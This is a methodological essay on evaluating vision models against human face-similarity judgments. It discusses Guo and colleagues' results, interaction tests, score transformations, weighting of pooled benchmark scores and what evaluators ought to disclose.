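### Similarity to the training images

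Training on Basel faces may have helped the inverse renderer on Basel heads, and training on photographs may have helped the photo identifier on photorealistic faces. The winner could then have changed simply because networks do best on images like those they trained on. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of the differences.

The identifiers and autoencoders offer a way to check, because the team trained one of each on photographs and one on Basel faces. If similarity to the training images decided the result, the network trained on photographs should lose on Basel heads and win on photorealistic faces. The table shows how far it was ahead on the controversial sets, with a minus sign where it was behind:

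| | Frontal Basel heads | Turned Basel heads | Photorealistic faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from similarity | Behind | Behind | Ahead |
| Identifiers | 0.085 | −0.189 | 0.154 |
| Autoencoders | 0.224 | 0.320 | −0.037 |

The identifiers fit the prediction in two of three cases, but the autoencoders don't fit it at all. The photo autoencoder was far ahead on Basel heads, though it had never trained on any, and had no advantage on photorealistic faces (its small deficit is not significant). Even the Basel identifier, which had not trained on photographs, beat the photo autoencoder by 0.111 on those faces.

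Similarity therefore explains at most part of the pattern, and the training task must matter too. Guo and colleagues suggest that autoencoders do poorly on varied images because they must preserve low-level detail to redraw each picture. The instructions may also have contributed. People who judged photorealistic faces were told to ignore the background, but the networks received the whole image, and an autoencoder has to encode the background to redraw it. Rerunning the networks with the backgrounds covered would show how much this matters.

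The inverse renderer is harder to assess because no version has been trained on photographs, which don't come with the shape and lighting values that the network has to learn. An evaluator could instead train a second inverse renderer on faces from different software and test both networks on both kinds of rendering. If each did well only on the kind it was trained on, the first network's success on Basel heads would be weak evidence about human vision.

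Differences in difficulty could also affect the comparison. The Basel identifier named 99.95% of its validation images correctly, compared with 95.7% for the photo identifier. Telling the invented people apart may have been too easy to require features like the ones humans use.

### Checking that the ranking really changed

A difference between two models can be significant on one kind of stimulus and not on another, even when the two results don't reliably differ from each other. On turned heads, the Basel identifier beat the object network by 0.075 in the controversial sets, which was significant, and by 0.033 in the random sets, which was not. These leads differ by only 0.042, with a standard error of about 0.037, so chance could easily explain the difference between them.

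The evaluator has to test whether the difference between models depends on the kind of stimulus (the interaction). The inverse renderer was 0.247 ahead of the photo identifier on controversial turned heads and 0.241 behind it on controversial photorealistic faces. The difference between the two models therefore changed by 0.488, or about 13 standard errors.

Guo and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which the differences between networks could vary with the kind of face and the sampling method, and compared it with simpler models that left out some of these interactions. The model with all the interactions did best on Akaike's information criterion, which measures how closely a model fits the data, with a penalty for each extra parameter.

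Their standard errors may be too small, however. The analysis allows for overall differences in score between sets, people and trials, but assumes that the difference between two networks is the same in all 12 sets of a condition. The team tried more complex versions, but these gave unstable estimates or failed to converge. A simple check is to calculate the difference between the networks separately for each set. If one network does better in 11 of the 12 sets, the result is more likely to hold for new faces than if two extreme sets produced most of the difference.

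Whether a difference grows or stays constant can also depend on the scale used to measure it. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a 100-kilometre drive, where speeding up from 40 to 50 kilometres an hour saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 saves only about 14. Similarly, one model's lead over another might grow between two kinds of stimulus on one scale and stay constant on another. If the models swap places, no order-preserving rescaling of their average scores can remove the change.

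This guarantee does not cover rescaling each trial's correlation before averaging, as the Fisher transformation does. Suppose network A swaps two neighbouring pairs in each of two trials, for a correlation of 0.943 in each. Network B gets the first trial exactly right and scores 0.486 in the second. A has the higher average correlation, at 0.94 compared with 0.74. But the Fisher transformation of a perfect correlation is infinite, so Guo and colleagues capped correlations just below 1, which turns a perfect score into a z of 7.25. B therefore has the higher average z, at 3.89 compared with 1.76.

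Replacing one such near-perfect trial in 55 with a perfect one would raise a network's average z by 0.1, which is as large as many of the differences in the results. Guo and colleagues also plot the ordinary correlations, and an evaluator should check that the same network wins on both scales.

### Pooling the scores

Guo and colleagues averaged the six conditions with equal weights to get one overall score for each model. The object network scored 0.443 below the ceiling, the photo identifier 0.456 and the inverse renderer 0.462. These three did not differ significantly from each other, and each did significantly better than the other three networks.

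Weighting the three kinds of face equally is still a choice, and it gives Basel heads two-thirds of the average because two of the three kinds are Basel heads. If Basel and photorealistic faces each counted for half, the gaps would be about 0.47 for both the object network and the photo identifier, and about 0.52 for the inverse renderer. The three-way tie therefore depends partly on how many kinds of Basel head the researchers included.

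*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) addresses this problem for benchmarks with many tasks. It observes that designers typically choose the weights arbitrarily, and argues that adding many very similar tasks should not change the outcome. It proposes calculating the weights from how similar the tasks are. An evaluator with only a few kinds of stimulus can group the similar ones by hand, average the results within each group and then average across groups.

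Scores can also affect an average unequally when their weights are equal. Brain-Score, the public ranking of vision models, averages a neural score and a behavioural score. In *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (2024), Ahlert, Klein and colleagues found that the behavioural score explained 95.25% of the variance in the overall score, and the neural score only 33.33%. (The two overlap, so the percentages add up to more than 100.) The behavioural scores varied more between models, so they had more effect on the ranking. The top two models overall came 71st and 75th on the neural score.

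Ahlert and colleagues tried two other ways of combining the measures. When they rescaled every measure to have the same spread before averaging, the resulting ranking correlated at 0.92 with the original. When they averaged each model's ranks instead, the correlation was only 0.47. With rescaling, adding another model to the comparison can change the existing models' scores. Averaging ranks ignores the size of the differences between models, so a trivial lead counts as much as a large one.

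Here is an example with invented scores, each a fraction of the noise ceiling. The last two columns give the pooled score, first with equal weights and then with 80% of the weight on photographs and 10% on each of the others:

| | Photographs | Controversial images | Abstract patterns | Equal weights | 80% photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.55 | **0.73** |
| Model B | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.55 | **0.60** | 0.67 |
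| Model C | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Model B wins when the three kinds of stimulus have equal weight. Model A overtakes it when photographs get about 56% of the weight and the other two kinds share the rest equally. Reporting this turning point is more useful than defending one set of weights, because readers can see whether their own priorities would change the result.

An evaluator can sometimes choose the weights based on the model's purpose. An engineer who needs to predict responses to everyday scenes can weight the score for each kind of image by how often that kind will occur. A scientist comparing theories of perception has no such frequencies, so the separate scores are the main result.

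Replacing weights with a vote doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose three kinds of stimulus rank the models A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two of the three kinds, so no model wins overall. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) studies when the rankings in a benchmark are consistent with a single shared ordering of the models, along which each measure has one peak. Majority votes can't form a cycle when the rankings have this structure. But a vote can still count similar stimuli twice. Among the three kinds of face, the inverse renderer would win because it has the best average on both kinds of Basel head.

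### When one model is never worse

A comparison doesn't need weights if one model beats the other on every kind of stimulus, as model B beats model C in the invented example. Guo and colleagues used a similar rule within each kind of face. One network dominates another if it does at least as well with both random and controversial sampling, and strictly better with at least one. By this rule, the photo identifier was the strongest network on photorealistic faces, even though the object network was level with it on the controversial sets.

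The same rule can cover all six conditions if "at least as well" means "not significantly worse". All five other networks then dominate the Basel autoencoder, and the inverse renderer dominates the photo autoencoder. There are no other cases of dominance, so the inverse renderer, the photo identifier, the object network and the Basel identifier remain. The Basel identifier was significantly worse than the other three in the pooled analysis, but it remains because each of them was significantly worse than it in at least one condition.

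An experiment with low statistical power makes dominance too easy to claim, because a model that is really worse may not be significantly worse. On random frontal heads, for example, the inverse renderer was 0.018 behind the photo autoencoder, but the 95% confidence interval extends to a deficit of 0.075. The evaluator should decide beforehand how large a deficit would matter, and claim dominance only if the interval excludes a deficit that large.

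### Which stimuli for which claim

The evaluator should write down the intended claim before choosing stimuli, because each kind of claim needs different evidence:

| Claim | Stimuli to use | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Model A predicts everyday responses better than model B | A random sample of natural images from the setting in question, without near-copies of training images | A has the higher average over the whole sample |
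| Model A is closer than model B to how people perceive | The same natural sample, plus controversial stimuli from at least two generators | A wins on at least one kind and is not meaningfully worse on any |
| A model lacks a particular mechanism | Abstract patterns that vary the relevant factor, with equally unfamiliar controls | The model fails when the factor matters and copes with the controls |
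| A model handles pose or lighting as people do | Rendered objects that vary in one respect at a time, and photographs of some real objects | The same changes cause errors in people and the model, in both sets |
| A training task explains a model's success | Any of these, with every task trained on every kind of image | The task wins whichever images the networks trained on |

If the budget covers only one kind of stimulus, the evaluator should limit the claim to that kind. An evaluator who tests only turned Basel heads can conclude that the inverse renderer predicts judgments of those heads better than the photo identifier does, but would need much more evidence to conclude that human face perception works by inverse rendering.

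Whoever publishes the results should disclose the following:

1. **Candidates.** List every model tested, its training images and the number of trained copies. For controversial stimuli, say which models the search targeted.
2. **Stimuli.** Name the source or generator and any limits on the search. Give the number of stimuli or sets made and discarded, and the rule for discarding them.
3. **People.** Report exclusions separately for each kind of stimulus. If a consistency check removes more people from the harder conditions, the remaining participants may no longer be comparable. Include the exact instructions, especially if they told people to ignore part of the image.
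4. **Differences in procedure.** State in what sense any stimuli are out-of-distribution, as Gifford and colleagues recommend. Their photographs stayed on screen for three seconds and their synthetic images for two, so the images were not the only thing that changed.
5. **Separate scores.** Give each model's score and the noise ceiling for every kind of stimulus, along with the layer or readout used. Report the interaction test before any pooled result.
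6. **Weights.** Say what the weights are, why they suit the claim and whether anyone had seen the scores before choosing them. Show how far they can change before a different model wins.
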